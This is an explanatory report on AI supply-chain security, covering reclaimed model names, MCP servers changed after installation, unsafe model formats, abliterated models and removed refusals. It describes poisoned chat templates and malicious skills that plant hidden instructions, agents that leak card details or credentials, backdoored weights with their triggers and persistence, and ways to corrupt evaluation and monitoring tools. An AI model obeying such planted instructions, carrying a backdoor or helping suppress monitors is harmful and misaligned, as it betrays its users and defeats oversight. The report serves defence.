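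The same thing can happen on Hugging Face. Suppose a lab called Northlake publishes `northlake/translator`, and other developers write that name into their programs. If Northlake deletes its account, the model disappears and those programs stop working. An attacker can then register the name `northlake` and upload another model called `translator`. The programs will work again, but with the attacker's files.

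A transfer is harder to notice. If another company buys Northlake and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their owners have no reason to edit them. But if someone then registers `northlake` and creates a model called `translator`, the redirect ends and the old address leads to that person's model, with no interruption to alert anyone.

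The security company Legit Security had already described the redirect problem under the name AIJacking. Its researchers collected old model names from archived copies of Hugging Face's website and looked for those that redirected elsewhere. They found tens of accounts whose former names they could register. One was `sberbank-ai`, the old name of `ai-forever`, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The number of those downloads that still used the old name is unknown. Hugging Face replied that its internal system for retiring popular names had missed this one, and staff added it by hand after the report.

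Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that the problem reached large cloud companies. They examined Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer customers a catalogue of models, many of them from Hugging Face. Each catalogue still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and Google's catalogue marked such models as verified.

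For each platform, the researchers registered one of the available account names and uploaded a model under the old address, with added code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, the code ran and gave them control of the environment hosting the model. On Google's platform, this was an isolated container with limited access. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the customer's model service, which an attacker could use as a foothold in the customer's cloud account. The researchers then removed the code.

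They also found vulnerable models on Google's data-science site, Kaggle, and found thousands of GitHub repositories that referred to names anyone could claim. They report no attacks by outsiders.

Google began daily scans after the researchers contacted it in February 2025 and now blocks deployment of models whose owners have disappeared. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* confirms that Microsoft and Hugging Face also received the findings, but neither account mentions a fix by either company.

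The most recent public evidence of Hugging Face's rule on deleted accounts' names is from September 2025. At that time, anyone could register a deleted account's name unless it was on the company's internal retirement list. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face advises users to request a specific revision of a model. If the user gives a commit hash, the download fails instead of delivering an impostor's model.

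### Dead listings for MCP servers

For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 MCP server listings from six directories between July and September 2025 and judged only 8,656 (49.1%) valid. They rejected empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates and projects with no changes for a year. The paper gives slightly different totals elsewhere, but the share stays close to half. A manual check of 500 entries agreed with the automatic filter 93.5% of the time.

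Most of the invalid listings were probably projects that never got going. Few can have been real MCP servers that people relied on and then lost, because Anthropic had introduced MCP less than a year before the study, and hardly any server could have gone a full year without changes. For the same reason, the paper's finding that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year is hard to believe, unless many listings linked to the wrong repository.

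Broken links have since appeared in the official registry as well. Kraishan's census of August 2026 found 2,548 servers, about 12% of the total, whose source repository no longer resolved. Some owners may have just made their code private. But if an owner deleted or renamed their GitHub account, someone else may be able to claim the old name. This often wouldn't affect installation, which uses a package or a remote address. However, a user who followed the link to inspect the code would see whatever the new owner had put there.

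### Which remedies work

In 2025, PyPI began checking whether the domains of its users' email addresses were about to expire. When one is, PyPI stops treating the address as verified and no longer sends password resets to it. By August, it had unverified more than 1,800 addresses. The check takes few resources and needs no action from the maintainer, who may be unreachable, but it can't detect a domain that is sold in the ordinary way. If the likely explanation of the node-ipc attack is correct, the same check on npm would have stopped it.

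The most reliable way to protect account names is never to make them available again. GitHub partly does this by permanently retiring a repository's full address if people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. This threshold excludes less popular projects, including most agent skills with a few dozen users. A popularity rule also failed at Hugging Face in the case of `sberbank-ai`.

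Hugging Face could avoid the threshold by reserving every old model address while still letting a new user take the account name. Someone else could then take the name `northlake` but could not publish a model called `translator` under it. This would take very little effort, and it would have blocked both cloud demonstrations, which depended on re-creating an exact address.

Adoption procedures let a new maintainer legitimately take over an abandoned name. On PyPI, applicants must show that they tried to reach the owner, that they have already improved the code in their own copy, and that publishing under a different name would not be good enough. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* observes that this process and npm's equivalent routinely take longer than copying the project and renaming it. Some delay is worthwhile, since the event-stream attacker got publishing rights with little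 more than an email. Copying and renaming is also safer for existing users, because nobody receives the new maintainer's code without choosing it, but those who don't switch keep the old flaws. Funding a successor before the maintainer leaves would avoid having to choose between adoption and copying.

Archived labels take almost no effort to add, and evidence from npm suggests that they lead users to remove abandoned packages sooner. GitHub has offered one since 2017 and PyPI since 2025. A maintainer has to add the label, so projects whose maintainers disappear without notice go unlabeled. The label also doesn't change the list of maintainers, and on PyPI a project's owner can remove it, so an attacker who takes over the owner's account can too. Departing maintainers protect their users better if they also revoke the publishing rights of colleagues who left earlier.

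## Tools that change after they are installed

A publisher can harm people who already use a tool by changing it, without stealing an account or using a look-alike name. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tool definitions, gives the example of a user who approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". The provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The name and version stay the same, so the client doesn't prompt the user to approve it again.

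### What an approval covers

The publisher of an MCP server can change it after installation by releasing an update, altering a remote service without a release, or rewriting the description that the model reads. npm's immutable versions protect only against updates, and only for users who request an exact version. The official MCP registry has a similar rule. Publishers can't edit a version's entry after submitting it and have to publish a new version, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation. For a remote server, however, this rule fixes little more than the address. If version 1.2.0 of a weather server points to `weather.example/mcp`, the operator can replace every tool at that address while the registry still shows version 1.2.0.

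The registry also doesn't check who controls the address. According to the Model Context Protocol project, signing in through GitHub proves that a publisher controls a GitHub account, but not that they control the domain that hosts the server. The registry required the address to match the publisher's verified name until November 2025, when a code change by joelverhagen (2025), *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL*, ended that requirement.

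Asking the user to confirm each call doesn't fully protect them from a tool that changes after it is installed. Someone who approves "send this email" can't see what else the MCP server will do with the message. Models have a similar problem, since a model's owner can change its behaviour by editing the template that formats its prompts.

### postmark-mcp

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use took its name from another company's product and was changed after it was published. Postmark, an email service, had put its MCP server's code on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published a copy on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The developer maintained 31 other packages, according to The Hacker News, and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

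The security company Koi counted fifteen versions that worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address at the publisher's domain, giftshop.club. Recipients couldn't see the address, and the AI assistant received the usual report that the email had been sent. The publisher could read whatever users sent through the tool, including invoices, internal memos and password resets.

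Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version. Koi's researchers contacted the publisher, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed on users' machines kept sending the emails. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

The Hacker News reports that phanpak first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. All fifteen working versions thus appeared within about two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that earn trust over months. A long list of versions is therefore weak evidence that a tool has a track record. A public malware database listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)).

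The only measured figure is the package's total of 1,643 downloads, which includes downloads of the harmless versions. To estimate the damage, Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

Koi calls this a guess, and it is probably too high. It treats every active download as a separate organisation, although one developer may install a package several times. Automated mirrors and security scanners also download new npm releases, and sixteen releases in two days would have led to many such downloads. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim. Even if there were only a few real users, the malicious line could have exposed their sensitive messages. Anyone who had fixed the version at 1.0.15 would have avoided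 it.

### A census of the registry

Kraishan compared successive versions of the entries in the official MCP registry to find out how common later changes are. The August 2026 snapshot held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. The comparison covered each server's description, packages and remote addresses, the only things the registry records about what a server offers.

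Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 40.6% had changed silently. Kraishan counts a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. The publisher still has to submit a new registry version, which leaves a record, but nothing notifies people who installed the server earlier.

The 40.6% rate of silent changes among servers with more than one version overstates the danger. It counts every rewritten description, even if the publisher only corrected a typo, and 36.4% of these servers had rewritten theirs. The model is guided by the longer tool descriptions that the server sends directly to the client, not by the registry's own descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters. When the 12,743 servers with only one version are included, about 17% of the registry's servers had changed silently.

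A more worrying group of 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and thinks most were surely routine, as when a developer changes hosting company. However, a takeover would look the same in the registry.

When a server moves to a new host, the effect on existing users depends on their client. An application that looks up the server's name again will connect to the new host. One that saved the old address will keep contacting the old host, which is also a risk if the domain expires and someone else buys it.

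### How often tools change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry through 120 snapshots taken over 89 days between April and July 2026. Three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. This fits Kraishan's finding that about 21% of all servers had changes in at least one of the three fields.

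Extrapolating from the daily rate of change overstates how many servers change in a month, because the same servers change repeatedly. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days. Bharti found that 11.9% had changed, and only 3.3% had changed their descriptions.

Many changes also come early. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed, at least half first changed on the day they appeared. Bharti followed 5,594 new servers for ten weeks and found that their rate of change fell from 20.2 to 6.9 per 1,000 servers a day. A publisher who corrects a listing on its first day probably affects few users, so the later, less frequent changes matter most for security.

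The tools themselves change much more than their registry entries. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that publishers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, mostly because developers had deployed them incorrectly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 464 working servers on the public internet in July 2026 and could not reach 193 of them (41.6%) three days later. Many of those were probably temporary test deployments, so the loss rate is likely lower for servers that people rely on.

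Even a tool at a fixed version can behave differently from one week to the next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded the responses of 59 tools from 16 published servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation, although the researchers had fixed the server versions:

- Three weather tools returned updated content, as they should.
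- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation gradually came to give completely different answers.
- Three tools changed their error messages after a reinstallation, because the servers accepted a range of versions of a library they depended on.

The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. Even if a user pins a server's version, the data it fetches and the remote services it calls can still change, as can its dependencies if there is no lock file.

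### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the others' odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of the silently changed servers would.

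The result does not mean that changing a description makes a server unsafe. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers that accept network connections without proper authentication, a problem unrelated to rewording an entry. Kraishan suggests that hasty development leads to both the missing authentication and the rewording. The comparison also did not adjust for a project's age or amount of code. Older and larger projects had more findings, and older projects have had more time to change their entries.

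These findings are also not evidence of malice. A manual check of 294 findings of all severities confirmed only 56%. After adjusting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness, down from the 11.1% the scanner flagged. Silent changes are therefore an easy way to choose which servers to inspect first, but they are weak grounds for accusing a publisher.

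GitHub stars are even less useful, with almost no correlation to the number of findings (0.008, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Kraishan divided the servers into ten groups by popularity, serious findings were most common in the second least popular group (18.6%) and least common in the most popular (7.5%), with no steady trend in between.

One reason is that half of the scanned servers had no stars, so star counts can't distinguish most of these servers from one another. Popular servers also tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more to flag.

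### The search for poisoned descriptions

The census found no overt tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to read a password file and conceal this from the user. Kraishan's scanner checked 14,353 servers for phrases typical of such instructions. Statistically, zero matches suggest that fewer than 0.027% of servers are poisoned this way.

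That limit is too low, because the scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched. Zero cases in 4,238 gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, which is still less than one in a thousand, so the crude attacks in published demonstrations were rare in the registry's public code.

The result is only weak evidence about subtler attacks. A poisoned description can avoid the phrases the scanner looks for, and Kraishan had no real examples to measure how many such descriptions it would miss. A remote server can send text that doesn't appear in its public code, or add it after a scan. The scanner would also have found nothing wrong with the descriptions in `postmark-mcp`, because the malicious line was in the code that sent the emails.

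Padilla tested live servers instead of source code and reported tool-poisoning findings for 47 of 414. The tests looked for suspicious phrases and checked whether tools had changed without notice by comparing two copies of each server's tool list, taken at least 30 seconds apart or before and after a call. Padilla warns that the counts come from rules of thumb of unknown accuracy. They don't show that 11% of servers are malicious, and the tests would have missed a change made a week later.

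### Remedies and their adoption

Kraishan proposes that the registry record each version of a server's tool definitions, meaning the tools' names, descriptions and accepted inputs. Clients could then show users what had changed. The registry had not adopted this by August 2026. A related proposal would make servers publish a short fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) of every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that had already built similar checks.

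The protocol's July 2026 specification didn't include the proposal either. Its list of changes does include two features that help clients keep up to date (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). Clients can sign up for notices that a server's tools have changed, and servers must state how long clients may reuse a saved tool list. But a malicious operator can leave out the notice, and a client that fetches a fresh list doesn't have to ask the user about it.

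A second proposal is to ask users for consent again when a server moves to another host. The registry has not adopted this, and it loosened its rules on addresses in 2025. The charter of the protocol's security group, published by the Model Context Protocol project, still lists as an open topic whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask for consent again, or a security incident.

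Asking users to consent again when a server moves to a new host would rarely interrupt them. Kraishan counted 441 such moves in the registry's first eleven months, or about one for every 49 servers. Prompts about rewritten registry descriptions would also be manageable. Bharti measured about two such changes a day per 1,000 servers, so a user with ten servers would see roughly seven prompts a year. Prompts about tool definitions would probably be more frequent, and users who see too many may approve them without reading.

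Without waiting for the registry, a client can save a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves it. If the hash later changes, the client can stop and ask the user before continuing. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between agents and servers, includes this check. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported that clients at the time didn't alert users to changed definitions. Some may have added a warning since.

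No single measure covers every kind of change:

| Measure | Malicious code in a package update, as in `postmark-mcp` | A remote operator rewrites a description | A server moves to another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact package version | Prevents it from arriving | No protection | No protection |
| Tool definitions recorded in the registry | Not detected | Detected if the client compares them with the live text | Not detected unless the definitions change too |
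| Client-side hash of definitions | Not detected | Detected | Not detected unless the definitions change too |
| Renewed consent for a new host | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |

None of these measures detects when an operator changes the program behind a remote address but leaves the description unchanged. Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID for this case. It records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test requests, later resends a random selection of those requests, and blocks the tool if the new answers differ too much from the recorded ones.

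In a trial with 16 agent tasks, researchers replaced tools with altered versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without a check that sends test requests to the tools, and in nine tasks with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The agent's measured success rate was 100% with and without the altered tools, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

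A full check can take up to 512 requests per tool, and ProbeID may block a legitimate update until someone records new answers. It also can't detect side effects, so a server that secretly copies every email while returning the normal confirmation would pass.

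## What a malicious model or tool can do to an AI system

Stolen accounts, look-alike names, reclaimed names and silent changes all let an attacker deliver a file. The harm depends on what the file contains. It may hold a program that steals passwords, as much of the malware on package registries does. It may also hold text that changes a language model's behaviour, or model weights that misbehave only in certain situations. Some publishers also remove a model's safeguards and say so.

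### Code that runs when a model loads

Many machine-learning programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding those objects, and a step can call almost any function on the machine. A program that opens a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code before it uses the model. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found models on the hub that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer.

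Other formats carry less risk. One of the most common is GGUF, which packs a quantised model and its settings into a single file.

| Format | Can a malicious file run code when a program loads it? |
|---|---|
| Pickle, including complete PyTorch models | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | The loader should prevent it, but versions before 2.6 had a flaw |
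| Keras in "safe mode" | The loader should prevent it, but researchers have found ways around it |
| GGUF | Not normally, though one loader had such a flaw in 2024 |
| safetensors | No, unless the loader itself has a flaw |

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loaders that advertise protection. Each flaw let a model file run any code the attacker chose. Keras, for example, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain data format, but its loader must turn that description into working objects, and flaws in that step can let an attacker's code run. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that labels such as "safe mode" strongly influenced how secure they felt.

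The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's weights and a short header that describes them. Its loader also rejects any file with extra bytes after the weights listed in the header, so an attacker can't hide a program at the end.

Safetensors only stops the weights file from running code. Python code in the same repository can still run through `trust_remote_code`, as it did with the fake Qwen2 models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a fake Llama model used the same setting to start a credential stealer before the program had read any weights. Safetensors also doesn't protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

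### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long piece of text. A small program supplied with the model, called the chat template, produces that text and marks who wrote each part. It runs every time the model replies.

Anyone who republishes a model can edit its chat template without touching the weights. A poisoned template checks the conversation for a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds an instruction, never shown to the user, at the top of the model's input, where instructions from whoever runs the application normally go. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

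*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on 18 open models. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and barely changed when it was absent. In another experiment, the instruction made models include the attacker's web address in their answers about 90% of the time.

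The researchers then used poisoned models in two popular open-source agents. A web-browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent asked to "make it production ready" tidied up the application but also added a link to the attacker's script, and didn't mention the link in its explanation.

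On AgentDojo, a standard test that sets agents office and banking tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, so the lower rate is not a sign that it recognised the attack.

Existing defences did little against poisoned templates, because most look for hostile instructions in the web pages and emails an agent reads, whereas a poisoned template puts its instruction among the application's own. One defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks. Limiting the code a template can run doesn't help, because the template only has to add words.

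Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. The models passed the automated scans, and the researchers later removed them. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio about the problem, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

Comparing a template with the original developer's version would reveal the change, but it would also flag many harmless edits, because companies often customise their templates. Manual review may be practical, since a hub could review each new template once and the researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories.

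### The Malspark scan

Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models from two accounts. The five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

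An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which had 1,946 of the downloads (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Each file contained a Windows trojan after the end of the model's data, in a section that the programs that run models never read. Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates made the models start every reply with a command that would extract and launch the trojan.

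The trojan could infect a computer only if the user ran the command, so loading the model was not enough. Once active, it could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and record from the webcam. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out that people who downloaded the files before the 26th also have the trojan, but not the template that triggers it.

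The other account, timdedid, targeted agents instead of people. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template in its three models added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found another copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, a separate service for sharing models, where it showed 173 downloads.

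Despite the title of Düzgün's report, the 2,428 downloads are not a count of victims, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

The finding is also a poor measure of how common malicious models are. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, which puts the rate at about one in 45,000. But this is a minimum, for several reasons:

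- Malspark read 572,184 templates without running any models, so it could not have found weights that misbehave on a trigger.
- The scan covered a single day. Mir2k's templates had been clean until that same day.
- Models that Hugging Face had already removed were not there to find.
- Fogel and colleagues note that an attacker can disguise a template's logic to get past a scanner that looks for known patterns.

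### Instructions in agent skills

An agent skill consists of instructions, so an attacker can put malicious ones directly in it instead of hiding them in a template. Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of the 98,380 skills they collected, or 0.16%. They searched the collection for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 skills to test. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, then reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously.

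Most of the malicious skills either used code to steal credentials or used written instructions to make the agent act against its user. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54% of them. The registries removed all 157. There may have been more malicious skills, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern.

Pandey and colleagues call a hijacked agent a "confused deputy", a long-standing computer security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person.

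A skill's author can declare which tools it uses, but this offers little protection. In at least one major agent, the declaration removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what their files could do.

### Weights trained to misbehave

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that its output more closely matches the training examples. If some examples pair a rare phrase with harmful behaviour, the model can learn to behave that way whenever the phrase appears. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor, and the phrase its trigger. The other examples teach the model to behave normally, so it performs well in tests that don't include the trigger. The rule is spread across millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read it as they could a line of code.

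The trigger for malicious behavior can be as ordinary as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that worked normally until the system date reached 2026, then began making an extra tool call that leaked credentials.

An attacker needs little data to plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

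The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning that taught finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behavior.

Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours to teach a model, and more complex behaviours may need more data. The low number of poisoned examples needed matters most for shared datasets and text from the public web, where an attacker controls only a small part of a model's training data. Someone who publishes their own fine-tuned model controls all of its fine-tuning data and can include as much poisoned data as they like.

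**Whether later training removes a backdoor.** The evidence is mixed, and the result depends on how the attacker planted it:

- In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data. With one type of poisoned document, the backdoor survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With another type it was much weaker.
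- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that had worked every time still worked in 7% to 20% of cases after clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest. A version designed to last still worked in 21% to 74% of cases after fine-tuning.
- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor worked more than 90% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, switched it off in a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

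A developer who builds on someone else's model can't count on further training to remove a backdoor. Most people who download a finished model don't train it further, so any backdoor in it remains fully effective.

The best detectors find many simple backdoors. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for repeated phrases in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small. On a hub with three million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

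Other methods only partly identify a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Attackers who knew the detection rule could train a model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found the trigger's subject but not the exact trigger. For a model that reacted to a code word about deployment, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

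Backdoor triggers are still hard to find when they vary or consist of a writing style instead of a fixed phrase, according to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments, so the results don't show how often anyone has published such a model to attack real users.

### Models with their refusals removed

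Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help writing malware. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Disabling that part, a technique now called abliteration, makes the model much more likely to answer such requests (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A public tool called Heretic can remove a model's safety training.

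Publishers of these models advertise the change, so no deception is involved. Hugging Face hosts thousands of them, but the count depends on the method. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a broader keyword search, sorted the results with a language model, and counted 12,360 repositories. Only 3,471 of these held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed copies, which stay available if Hugging Face removes the original.

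*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten open models and found that people had already published versions of nine of them without refusals. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed for break-ins or generating malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was designed for either. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", but the same account still offered other unrestricted models in November. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that only 16.5% of 11,598 uncensored models carried the platform's content warning.

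Abliteration, which suppresses a model's refusals, becomes riskier as the underlying model becomes more capable. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, argues that abliteration just turns a model into "an answering machine", and many users probably only want fewer needless refusals.

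Demand for uncensored models also helps ordinary criminals. All five models in the Malspark scan had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. The original developer usually doesn't offer such a version, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger.

### Four paths to AI safety harm

A malicious model or tool can make an agent serve someone other than its user, and attackers have released real tools that attempt this. The `postmark-mcp` server copied users' emails to its publisher, and many of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found carried instructions against the user's interests. It is unknown how many agents acted on such instructions outside a laboratory. Researchers have shown full attacks on working agents using poisoned templates, and the timdedid models were a real attempt at this kind of attack. Backdoored weights have been demonstrated only in laboratories.

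AI developers use automated tests to judge whether a model is safe to release, and monitoring software to watch it afterwards. Both depend on other software packages, and an attacker who altered one of those packages could raise a dangerous model's test scores or suppress a monitor's alerts.

This danger is still theoretical. The closest real case is the compromised security scanner behind the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, since someone who controls a scanner's code can also change what it reports. Many monitors are themselves language models, and the accuracy results from Fogel and colleagues suggest that a poisoned template could make such a monitor miss problems, though they did not test this.

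Researchers have also shown that a backdoored model passes a test that lacks the trigger, even when the testing software is unchanged. For example, the agent in *SilentCall* would have looked safe in any evaluation with a date before 2026.

One flawed component can end up in many AI applications, as has happened repeatedly with ordinary software. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. They found 139,475 that used outdated toolkits with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. Another 27 contained hidden malicious code, which in some cases had lasted more than a year and spread as users copied the applications.

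Models can spread a weakness in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text classifier in a pickle format that scanners had flagged as unsafe. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face. None of the recurring patterns they found in code that used flagged models included a check on where the model came from.

The greater safety concern is that a backdoor in one popular base model could make many products misbehave at once. This is technically plausible, since the persistence experiments show that a backdoor can survive in a model derived from the original, but no such incident is known.

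**Safeguards lost downstream.** Open models already commonly lose their safeguards when other people modify them, and this happens in public. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model, so some people may use one without looking for it. Safeguards can also disappear by accident, since each round of fine-tuning may weaken them. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. A determined criminal could remove the refusals without help from a hub, so the additional harm is uncertain, and nobody has measured it well. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argues that offering finished models to everyone is still very different from a criminal removing the refusals alone.

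### How much of this is ordinary software security

Most of the known attacks support the sceptical view that these are ordinary software security problems under a new name. The fake Privacy Filter installed a standard password stealer, and The Hacker News reports that six more repositories on Hugging Face used a similar program to deliver it. Attackers compromised LiteLLM with stolen credentials, and Mir2k's trojan would have worked just as well inside a pirated game.

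*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected 312,868 security discussions among developers from AI projects and analysed a sample of 753. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Companies already know how to deal with both. A team that pins its dependencies, avoids pickle files and protects its credentials would have avoided much of the harm victims have confirmed.

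Standard software defences work less well for text and weights. A scanner for malicious code finds nothing wrong with a poisoned template, because the template contains only normal formatting logic and a sentence in plain English. Isolating the program helps only if the agent inside has little access, but people use agents because they have access to email, files and payment details. A backdoored model may have no faulty line of code to patch. Better logins and signed releases would not affect abliterated models, because those don't involve an intruder.

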